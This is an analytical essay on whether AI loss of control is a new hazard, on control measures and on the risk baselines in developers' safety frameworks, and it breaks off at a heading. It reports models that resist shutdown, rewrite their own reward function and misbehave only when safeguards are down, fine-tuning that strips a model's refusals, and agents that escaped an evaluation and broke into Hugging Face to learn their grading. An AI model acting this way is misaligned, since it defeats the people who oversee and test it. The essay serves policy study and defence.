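Terrorists and burglars already adapt to new defences, but an adversary that nobody recruited seems new. French transport officials, for example, apply their consistency rule to accidents and deal with deliberate attacks separately. An escaped AI system would fit neither procedure well, because it could cause harm that no person intended while adapting to each defence as an attacker does.

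Safety calculations change greatly if a machine can choose when to misbehave. Suppose a machine's monitor and shutdown switch each fail for one hour in every thousand, and the machine malfunctions at random for one hour in every thousand. If these faults are independent, all three coincide in one hour in a billion. Now suppose the machine can tell when both safeguards are down, and misbehaves then and only then. Harm occurs in one hour in a million, a thousand times as often, with the same safeguards.

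The second figure assumes that the system can recognise its own situation. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to do this reliably in experiments, and that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they rated 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, asking whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and would carry over to real use. They judged situational awareness "weakly implausible", partly because a model that recognises a test may only have memorised a public benchmark. But this was the only verdict that a more generous scoring would have reversed, and the review covers models released up to mid-2025, which is old for this field.

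Resistance to shutdown received a slightly higher rating, "weakly plausible". In one of the reviewed studies, Lynch and colleagues put 16 major models into staged crises and found that models acted to preserve themselves. Uuk and colleagues point out that the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to keep its goal. The models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than protecting themselves. The evidence supports the claim that an AI system can act against shutdown in a laboratory, but it doesn't show how often one would do so in ordinary use.

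Older industries can count failures per flight-hour or reactor-year, but nobody has a comparable background rate for bounded or strict losses of control. A short clean record would help very little. If 1,000 models each ran for a year without a bounded loss, regulators could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about three in a thousand per model per year. That ceiling is 30 times the American limit for damage to a reactor's core. Regulators could also infer little from such a record about next year's models, which may be more capable, or about models that behave well because they recognise a test.

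The worst outcomes also cannot be undone. The United States tightened its oversight of federal dams after several had failed, which it could do because the country survived. Nobody would be able to write better rules after a strict loss of control. Uuk and colleagues therefore regard monitoring after release as necessary but insufficient, since people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them to their cause or recover from them.

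The argument that loss of control is a new class of hazard rests mainly on the AI system itself pursuing the harmful course and being able to respond to countermeasures. The lack of a historical record and the irreversible outcomes do not by themselves make the hazard new, since an engineered pathogen unlike any known one would also have no background rate, and deaths in an epidemic cannot be undone either. But they make loss of control much harder to regulate by trial and error.

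### The missing comparison

The reply to the charge of bias proceeds as follows:

1. To show that a strict limit is inconsistent, a critic must name a comparable risk that the same authorities treat more gently.
2. For AI misuse the critic can do so, since governments tolerate some risk that people will cause epidemics and cyberattacks without AI.
3. For loss of control, the comparable risk would have to come from an older product that can escape its operators and act against their efforts to stop it.
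4. No regulator seems to be tolerating such a product, though people have proposed several historical precedents.
5. A strict limit on loss of control therefore spares no older source of the same hazard, and the charge in its usual form has no target.

The first step needs care, because a critic can always find some larger risk that people accept. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Fallacies of risk* (2004), calls it the sheer size fallacy to argue that people who accept one risk should therefore accept any smaller one. His examples, in a passage that Curry (2013) reproduces, include a chemical exposure less dangerous than lightning, but nobody has to choose between the two. Comparing two risks can directly guide a decision only if they belong to alternatives in that decision.

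Huber's sweeteners pass this test because buyers choose between them. Loss of control and road accidents generally fail it, because refusing to license an AI model does not usually cause more car crashes.

A critic who says that AI faces a stricter tolerance has to know what that tolerance is, and often none has been set. For example, the developer xAI specifies a size of harm for catastrophic misuse, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it set no tolerance for loss of control, the other main risk its policy covers.

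Critics have a good answer to the third step, which is to compare outcomes instead of products. All eight bounded scenarios in the Apollo review end in familiar kinds of harm: two critical infrastructure failures, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation. If a hazard is a kind of harm, whatever causes it, then much of what people fear from loss of control is an old hazard with a new source. Governments already accept some risk of power cuts from storms and bad software, so critics can ask why they should be stricter about a power cut that an AI system causes.

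The objection is right about part of the harm. Let *p* be the probability of an incident, *D* the damage that an older cause could equally have done, and *R* everything extra that follows because people cannot readily stop the system. The expected harm is

*p* × (*D* + *R*).

After a storm cuts the power, the storm passes and crews repair the lines. An AI system that has cut the power may still be running and may cut it again, and people may have to replace the servers it runs on. All of this belongs to *R*. Existing tolerances for power cuts provide a standard for *D* but not for *R*.

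The strength of the consistency objection therefore depends on the degree of loss of control. For the deleted database, *R* is close to zero. People often lose data to faulty software and careless colleagues, so a rule that treated the AI's mistake as a national emergency would clearly be new-risk bias. In a strict loss of control, *R* is nearly all of the harm, and existing tolerances offer almost no guidance. Bounded losses fall in between, and a critic could fairly ask regulators how much of their strictness about these losses reflects the ordinary damage and how much reflects the difficulty of stopping the system.

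The argument from the missing comparison also proves less than its supporters may want. It shows only that a strict limit on loss of control need not be inconsistent. The limit could still be a bad one, because the danger is tiny or the burden enormous. A government that spent a tenth of its budget on an imaginary hazard with no older counterpart would not be treating new hazards more strictly than old ones, but it would be wasting a great deal of money.

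### Objections that survive

Several of Huber's complaints can apply even to a hazard with no older source. Some concern bias, and others are disagreements about evidence and cost that arise over any dangerous product.

Under screening, missing evidence counts against the applicant, which is unusually harsh when the hazard is loss of control. Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may never be able to run realistic experiments on the most dangerous properties responsibly. A company that had to prove its model could not escape would face the same limit. The burden of proof would therefore decide the outcome before anyone had looked at the evidence. An agency that demanded such proof might have to refuse every advanced model, while an agency that first had to prove a significant risk, as OSHA must for workplace chemicals, might never be able to issue a rule.

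The complaint is about bias only if the law places the burden of uncertainty on AI developers but not on those engaged in an older activity that is equally uncertain and could do equally lasting damage. Otherwise, the dispute is about who should bear that burden. The possibility of irreversible harm is a reasonable basis for placing more of it on the developer, but it does not justify demanding proof that nobody could supply.

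Uuk and colleagues ask regulators not to apply one threshold of evidence to every kind of risk. They argue that the evidence for loss of control will tend to look weaker than the evidence for dangers with simpler causes, even if loss of control is as serious. They are probably right about the evidence, but a rule that accepts weaker evidence whenever evidence is hard to get would also let in any imagined catastrophe that nobody can test. Weak evidence justifies cheap precautions better than expensive ones, and Uuk and colleagues mainly ask for more monitoring and better tests.

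Huber also warned that people easily overestimate a danger that has not yet killed anyone. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) concede that there is hard evidence of malicious use but not yet of AI's potential for loss of control. They still write that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. That may be true, but it does not show that the probability is close to 5%. Uuk and colleagues note a bias in their sample, because they chose studies partly for their influence and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

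One experiment in that sample can support either side. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. Critics can argue that this may overstate the danger, since it happened in fewer than 1% of cases in the test environments, after training designed to encourage it. Defenders can reply that neither retraining the models not to cheat nor training them to be harmless got rid of the behavior, and that the tests may understate the danger because newer models are more capable.

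This is a dispute about evidence. A critic who alleges bias would need to show that forecasters exaggerate new dangers more than old ones of the same size. Huber described how this could happen but did not measure it.

Delaying a model can mean forgoing benefits, such as a drug it might have helped to find, whether or not loss of control has an older source. The size of these losses would have to be estimated. If Huber is right that legislators overlook them, that bias could distort rules on loss of control as easily as rules on food additives. The remedy is to count the benefits properly, and the count might still favour a strict limit.

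Finally, critics can say that other speculative catastrophes get less attention, which is much closer to the original charge. Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities causes a long collapse of agriculture, has no background rate either and could also be irreversible. The two hazards compete for the same public money and expert staff, so they are alternatives in one spending decision, and Hansson's test does not rule out comparing them. If $100 million would prevent twice as many expected deaths from nuclear winter as from loss of control, a government that spends it on AI because AI is in the news shows a bias towards the newer danger.

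Critics would still have to show that such an imbalance exists. Uuk and colleagues report that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American institute focuses on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attention to loss of control therefore varies by country, and in some it may be too low. Even where critics can show an imbalance, the better remedy may be to spend more on nuclear winter rather than less on AI.

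## Two views that reject the division

Some writers reject the division between AI misuse as an old danger and loss of control as a new one because they think both are old. They argue that people have long had to control powerful machines and colleagues they could not fully trust. If they are right, the consistency objection applies to loss of control as well. Others think AI changes misuse so much that even cyberattacks and biological weapons become new dangers. If so, the objection fails for both.

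### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), by two Princeton University computer scientists, is the most influential defence of the idea that both dangers are old. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions adapted. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), stresses that "normal" means AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, not that it is mundane or predictable.

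Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control in two steps. More capable systems may acquire more power, meaning the ability to change their environment, and powerful systems may then escape control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is very hard to prevent, so they focus on alignment, which means training systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting the power of capable systems.

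A company that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers could trust the agent's training, or it could have an employee approve every payment, though the employee would probably start approving them without looking. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods between these extremes. Under the security principle of least privilege, the agent would have access to supplier accounts but not to the payroll. A circuit breaker would halt it if payments passed a set limit, and a delay would let staff reverse mistakes. Simpler and more reliable programs could check its work.

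They also expect companies to want control over their AI systems for commercial reasons. Among self-driving car firms, the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost a licence and fell behind. People will trust a system with important tasks only after it has done minor ones reliably, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would not be given more responsibility.

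A system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for deception, and they can also look for it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems.

They treat misuse similarly. As in Kapoor's earlier work on open models, they would put the main defences at later stages of an attack, where it makes no difference whether the attacker consulted a chatbot or a website. Mail filters and safer browsers, for example, protect people from fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. They consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

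### Human insiders and failed control systems

Critics who see control as ordinary engineering can compare an AI system that misbehaves to an employee who does. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, develops this comparison in his October 2026 essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He asks companies to treat AI models as they treat insiders, the people who already have access to important systems. An insider can be dangerous without being malicious, since any capable person with access can make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. Companies have decades of practice with this problem. They verify each person's identity, limit what that person can access, and log their actions.

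In *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), Nadella gives companies seven rules, including one for an emergency brake. He deliberately sets aside alignment and says the controls must be outside the model, following a principle from the 1970s that a program should not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act applies the same idea to a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers, treating this as a form of insider threat.

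Safety engineers have a method for analysing failures of control in general. In Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), safety means keeping a system within set limits, so an accident is by definition a loss of control. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such failures in advance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that contain AI.

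The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, showing who can act on what and what information comes back, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. Finally, the analyst looks for the causes. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which for the company with the payment agent would look like this:

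- Staff do not suspend the agent when they should, because its reports look normal.
- They suspend it when nothing is wrong, and suppliers go unpaid.
- They suspend it after the money has gone.
- They suspend it for too short a time, and it resumes before anyone has found the fault.

Barrett and colleagues list causes particularly relevant to AI. An AI system may process information much faster than its controllers, so a sensible command arrives too late. It may also have goals its designers did not intend, and obey commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. The second cause is close to what people usually fear from loss of control, and it fits easily into the method.

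Engineers have also applied STPA to organisations, where one chief executive directs thousands of people who collectively know far more. Barrett and colleagues use this as a precedent for a weaker intelligence controlling a stronger one. They concede that AI may differ in kind from human organisations in its speed and in how far it can scale up deception. Their study covers only the simple case in which people control a system that contains AI, and leaves out interacting agents and self-improving systems. They consider it an open question whether STPA would work for AI that exceeds human abilities in general.

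### Old methods without an old tolerance

If loss of control is an insider problem, a critic can ask why an AI agent with access to the payroll should face stricter rules than a payroll clerk. The question is reasonable for losses that a clerk could also cause. A company that accepts some employee theft because preventing all of it would cost too much has no obvious reason to demand perfection from software that does the same job.

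But an established method for managing a danger does not establish how much risk is acceptable. STPA identifies ways control can fail, but not how often they happen or how often society will accept them. The insider comparison also gives no single standard. A shop assistant, a hospital pharmacist and a nuclear plant operator face very different checks because they could do very different amounts of damage. A consistent regulator would hold an AI system to the same checks as a human with similar access, and these could be strict for systems with access to dangerous equipment.

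Narayanan and Kapoor would have trouble making a numerical version of the objection. They argue that there are no similar past events useful for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. They compare it to the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Someone who takes this position cannot also claim that AI is no more dangerous than some older technology. They object to strict rules because they think governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a principle that would apply even if AI had no precedent.

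Human insiders also differ from one another, and many safeguards depend on this. Suppose a bank requires two employees to approve each large transfer, and one employee in a hundred is willing to steal. If the bank picks the two independently, both will be willing to steal in about one pair in 10,000. Now suppose the bank replaces them with two copies of one model, which has a one-in-a-hundred chance of having a flaw that makes it approve thefts. Both copies would share the flaw, so the safeguard is now a hundred times as likely to fail, even though the chance that any one approver would allow a theft is the same as before.

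Nadella partly answers this by keeping the controls outside the model. The bank could also keep a human as one of the approvers, or use a model from a different developer, although models with similar training may share flaws. Nadella allows models to test one another but warns that a company can end up using one system it does not understand to watch another. The insider comparison therefore still holds for a model in a well-designed organisation, but a company cannot assume that procedures designed for people will work as well when copies of a model replace those people.

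### What the normal-technology view has conceded

Other critics doubt that controls are enough. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes that control without alignment can reduce the risk sufficiently. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes the narrower point that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do, and that people cannot contain a loss of control they have not detected.

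Events in 2026 tested the claim that companies would take control seriously in their own interest. After OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke out of test environments, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. This matters because their original argument held that a system had to earn trust before it could do much damage, and a model under test has not yet earned that trust.

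They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, but they still see the incidents mainly as security failures. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the most prominent incident, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They do not think control is solved, and they want research on better methods, tools that make existing methods usable, changes in how companies are run, and liability for companies for what their agents do.

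Kapoor and Narayanan also find some support for their view in the incidents. The agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm, and they were bad at hiding their tracks. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as evidence that dangers will become visible gradually, in time for people to respond. But agents that hid their tracks well would be missing from the record. A defender could reply that agents are unlikely to go straight from clumsy to undetectable, and that people would catch some of those in between. That is plausible if abilities improve smoothly, but less so if they can jump in one field while lagging in others, an unevenness that Kapoor and Narayanan say they had underplayed.

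### AI as a new danger throughout

The legal scholars Arbel, Tokson and Lin make the opposite case in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They want governments to regulate both the particular uses of AI and the technology itself, from research and development onwards. They accept that AI may bring enormous benefits, but think the uncertainty about both benefits and harms justifies precaution. Legal doctrines that developed around earlier technologies are, they write, "ill-equipped to deal with the unique risk" of highly capable AI systems.

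They base this on a combination of properties. AI systems learn to do things that nobody programmed, and some of these abilities surprise their developers. The systems' inner workings are poorly understood. They act on the world through many channels, from websites to infrastructure and robots. People can copy them quickly and cheaply, and the systems may be able to copy themselves. They can increasingly make plans and carry them out without help.

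Most of these properties make both misuse and loss of control worse, which is why Arbel and colleagues do not draw a sharp line between them. They open with an experiment in which researchers asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and it gave them step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that getting instructions is not the hardest part of a biological attack. They treat the experiment mainly as a lesson about control, because a model that cost an estimated $5 million to train no longer behaved as its makers intended.

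A critic can answer that each of these properties has a precedent. Computer viruses copy themselves, doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, and the inventors of the internet did not foresee most of its uses. Arbel and colleagues can fairly reply that no earlier technology had all these properties at once. But a new combination is not necessarily more dangerous, and they would still have to show that this one is.

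### When more of the same becomes something new

The argument about misuse is easier to test because it depends on scale. A human expert who wanted to help terrorists could advise only a few and would risk arrest. A model can advise any number of people at once and keep answering their questions. Society has long tolerated textbooks that describe dangerous microbes, but it did so when few readers could use the information.

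Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people in the world would start an epidemic if they could, and that one in 5,000 of them has the skill, which makes two capable attackers. If AI models raise the share to one in 500, there are 20. The consistency objection can then be read in two ways, with opposite results. If society accepted a practice, namely free access to information, consistency requires it to let people consult models as they consult textbooks and to tolerate ten times as many capable attackers. If society accepted a level of risk, consistency requires it to bring the number back towards two, perhaps by strictly limiting the models.

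The second reading is better, since people tolerated the textbooks partly because little harm came from them. Scale can therefore weaken the consistency objection without making the hazard new. An epidemic caused by the twentieth attacker is the same kind of harm as one caused by the second. The old tolerance is still relevant, but AI would exhaust it faster.

Scale may produce a more fundamental change where defences have limited capacity. A national team that can handle five serious cyberattacks a month would deal with all of them if there were four. If the number rose tenfold to 40, the team would leave 35 unhandled. Past records would then be a poor guide to what happens next, because they come from a time when the team could handle every attack. People's tolerance for each attack would also be out of date, because they set it assuming that help would come.

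AI might also help someone design a pathogen or weapon that does not yet exist. Nobody has decided how much risk to accept from either. Epidemics of previously unknown diseases have long occurred naturally, however, so even this harm has a precedent. Defenders may still be in an unprecedented position if controls and treatments designed for known pathogens do not work against a new one.

The journalist Derek Thompson argues from such cases that AI is an abnormal technology, with dangers that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, reply that society has absorbed changes of scale before. Internet worms, programs that spread from one computer to another, created a new class of attack and caused billions of dollars of damage. Software makers responded by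 testing their products better, fixing flaws faster and paying people to report them, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Similarly, automated tools for finding software flaws have long outperformed people, and they became mainly a tool for defenders even though anyone could use them for free.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful, as for a while attackers had a large advantage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI, and want governments to help defend them. By September, they thought it plausible that better agents would upset the balance between attack and defence, and they called for urgent action, particularly on cyberattacks.

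Their reply is less reassuring about biology. A software company can patch millions of machines overnight, but nobody can protect millions of people from a disease that quickly. In their May essay, they rely instead on practical obstacles to an attack, including the need for hands-on skill. How much scale matters depends on whether those obstacles hold back nearly everyone or AI helps people past them too.

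Kapoor and Narayanan argue more convincingly that treating everything as new does harm. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions on encryption, which became the basis of online banking and commerce. Those restrictions are a strong example of new-risk bias in computing. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that strict controls on AI would last, because it has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need.

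These are reasons to doubt a policy, but they do not show that AI is like earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It allows that their policy conclusions may be right, because such an unusual technology makes it more urgent not to slow down defenders. So a person can think that AI is a new kind of danger and still oppose strict limits on it.

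### A familiar crime that nobody ordered

Sometimes a model commits an ordinary crime on its own initiative. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. If a person had done this, it would have been a routine case of computer intrusion.

The case does not fit neatly on either side of the division. The kind of harm is old, but it was not misuse, because no person intended it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, covers three incidents from that summer in which models acted against real systems without specific authorisation. The institute placed the incidents at Level 2 on its own scale for loss of control.

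Kapoor and Narayanan see the break-in as mainly a security failure for which the company should be liable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares it to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of hand and infected 10% of the machines on the internet. Nobody intended that damage either, and it prompted institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. On this view, a regulator can apply the level of risk that society already accepts from careless companies and their experiments.

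The insider comparison leads to the same classification but may justify stricter treatment. When an employee breaks into another company's computers, the law can punish the employee and hold the employer responsible. Fear of prison deters some employees, but an agent has no comparable reason to hold back. Keeping total deterrence the same therefore requires placing more of it on the company.

By Arbel and colleagues' reasoning, the crime's familiar name hides what is new about it. A system devised and carried out a plan its makers had not asked for, and criminal law, which usually looks for a person with a guilty mind, has no obvious defendant. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many people in AI safety drew a similar conclusion and saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment that would get worse as agents learned to conceal their reasoning.

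Barrett and colleagues' method does not require anyone to settle this, because an analyst would ask which control was missing or late regardless of whether the agents' intentions were old, new or non-existent.

Existing tolerances for computer crime cover damage that a human intruder could also have done, but not the extra harm from a system that people cannot easily stop. The Hugging Face case seems to have involved little of that extra harm, since the agents left clear traces. If more capable agents had committed the same crime, hidden the evidence and left working copies of themselves on other companies' machines, the intrusion would still have been a familiar kind of crime, but most of the danger would have come from the copies.

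## Which baseline AI is compared with, in law and in company rules

Many disputes about how dangerous an AI model is are about what to compare it with. A model that explains how to grow a dangerous microbe adds a lot of risk if people otherwise have only libraries and search engines, but very little if a dozen other models give the same explanation. Anyone who says that regulators treat AI too strictly or too leniently first has to choose between these baselines.

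Marginal risk is the difference that a model makes:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline.

Absolute risk is the total risk, whatever contributes to it. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI models, and a post-AI baseline is a world that already has the other available models. The name "pre-AI" is slightly misleading, because Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, give 2023-level technology as an example, and capable chatbots existed by then. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is stricter and estimates the risk if nobody used language models at all. In both versions the AI in the baseline stays fixed, whereas a post-AI baseline changes whenever someone releases a better model.

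Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly probability of an engineered epidemic was 0.3% before modern AI. Companies then release ten models, each slightly more capable than the last, and attackers always use the best one. Each release raises the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points. A regulator forbids any release that adds more than 0.2 points to the baseline.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added to post-AI baseline | Added to pre-AI baseline |
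|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2nd | 0.5% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 3rd | 0.6% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 10th | 1.3% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |

All ten models pass against a post-AI baseline, even though the risk ends up more than four times as high as it began. The third model fails against a pre-AI baseline.

A limit set as a percentage of the current risk lets each new increase be larger than the last. If each release may raise the risk by 10%, the risk can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and 6.7 times after 20. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth, and objects in particular to developers of open models who justify each release by comparing it with their previous one. Koessler and colleagues want companies to express any increase in absolute terms. They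 point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Comparing each model with a pre-AI baseline does not always catch the build-up of risk. Suppose the ten models are equally capable and each reaches different attackers. Each would add only 0.1 percentage points to the risk in a world without AI, so all ten would pass either test, and the risk would still reach 1.3%. Testing single models against a pre-AI baseline works when dangerous users move to the best model, but when each model adds its own risk, only a limit on the total is enough.

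### Rules that refer to competitors

The case for marginal tests is strong for misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Safeguards on such a model would inconvenience its users and prevent little misuse. A marginal test with a pre-AI baseline also addresses much of what critics of new-risk bias object to, because it excludes the danger that textbooks and search engines already create. It is usually easier to apply as well, because researchers can measure whether people get further with a model than without one, whereas nobody can say with confidence how likely an engineered epidemic is.

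The same framework adds that a comparison on the day of release isn't enough to judge how much harm an open model will do, because users can retrain it afterwards. Better reasoning also makes a model more practical to misuse if its safeguards are easy to bypass.

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers compare their models with human performance instead. Alaga and Chen worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines would make each model look safe while the combined risk became unacceptable. They ask developers to state their baseline and to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it gets too high.

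Some companies have gone further and made their safeguards depend on their rivals'. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

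The six differ a good deal. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools, which may include other models. Microsoft explicitly includes open models. Google DeepMind may adjust its security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered Google DeepMind's score for risk tolerance because the company's framework let it justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

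Meta's 2025 framework had perhaps the most permissive wording. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would reach the threshold, because the attack could happen using the other model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

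Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two to give reasons. Their argument was that if a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that one, so strict safeguards elsewhere achieve little. Let *r* be the risk from a company's model if it lowers its safeguards, and *s* the share of the dangerous use that would otherwise have gone to the rival's model. If the two models are equally dangerous, lowering the safeguards adds

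*r* × (1 − *s*).

When *s* is 1 the argument succeeds completely. When *s* is 0.6, lowering the safeguards adds 40% of *r*.

Williams and colleagues give several reasons to think *s* is below 1. An attacker may not know that the rival's model can help, or may find it hard to use, particularly if it is an open model that needs powerful computers. Someone already using a well-known chatbot may keep using it. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths, in which case the second adds danger even if everybody knows about the first. For accidents, *s* may be close to 0. If a model gives harmful health advice, the number of people it harms grows with the number who use it, whatever models other companies offer.

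A company would also have to establish that its rival's model has passed a capability threshold and has weaker safeguards. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to underrate those safeguards.

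Even accurate comparisons can lower standards. If every company may match the least careful one, a single company that becomes less careful can lower the whole industry's standards at once. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version, in which companies also take into account the models they expect rivals to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

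Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They acknowledge that similar reasoning occasionally appears in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already hold may add little risk. But governments regulate such laboratories closely. They also mention workers exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

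### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise now

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer has that clause.

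The commitment that the clause qualified has also changed, so the new policy is not simply stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

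An appendix lists the commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern highly capable models, roughly those that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, and will delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

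Anthropic's new policy changes what happens when the company does not know what its competitors are doing. Under the old policy, safeguards stayed in place unless Anthropic found that a competitor lacked them. Under the new one, Anthropic must delay only when it has good evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough. Without that evidence it is free to proceed, though it says it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

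The policy requires more openness about total risk than a purely marginal approach would. In regular risk reports, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if Anthropic's share of the industry's total is small. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers while the industry's risk is high, it must explain the comparison and the benefits. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide, but if the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

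Anthropic also uses different baselines for different dangers. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023. Its threshold for misaligned systems depends on whether they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, and it specifies no baseline.

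OpenAI has kept its competitor clause. Its *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, has a section on marginal risk, and the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, sets out the conditions. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

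The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. But if every company followed the same rule, they could all end up slightly more careful than the worst one.

Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the first of its models to reach the critical threshold for cyberattack. Only companies that reach a threshold later can use a competitor clause as an excuse, because the first to reach it has no more dangerous rival to point to.

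### California's textbook exception

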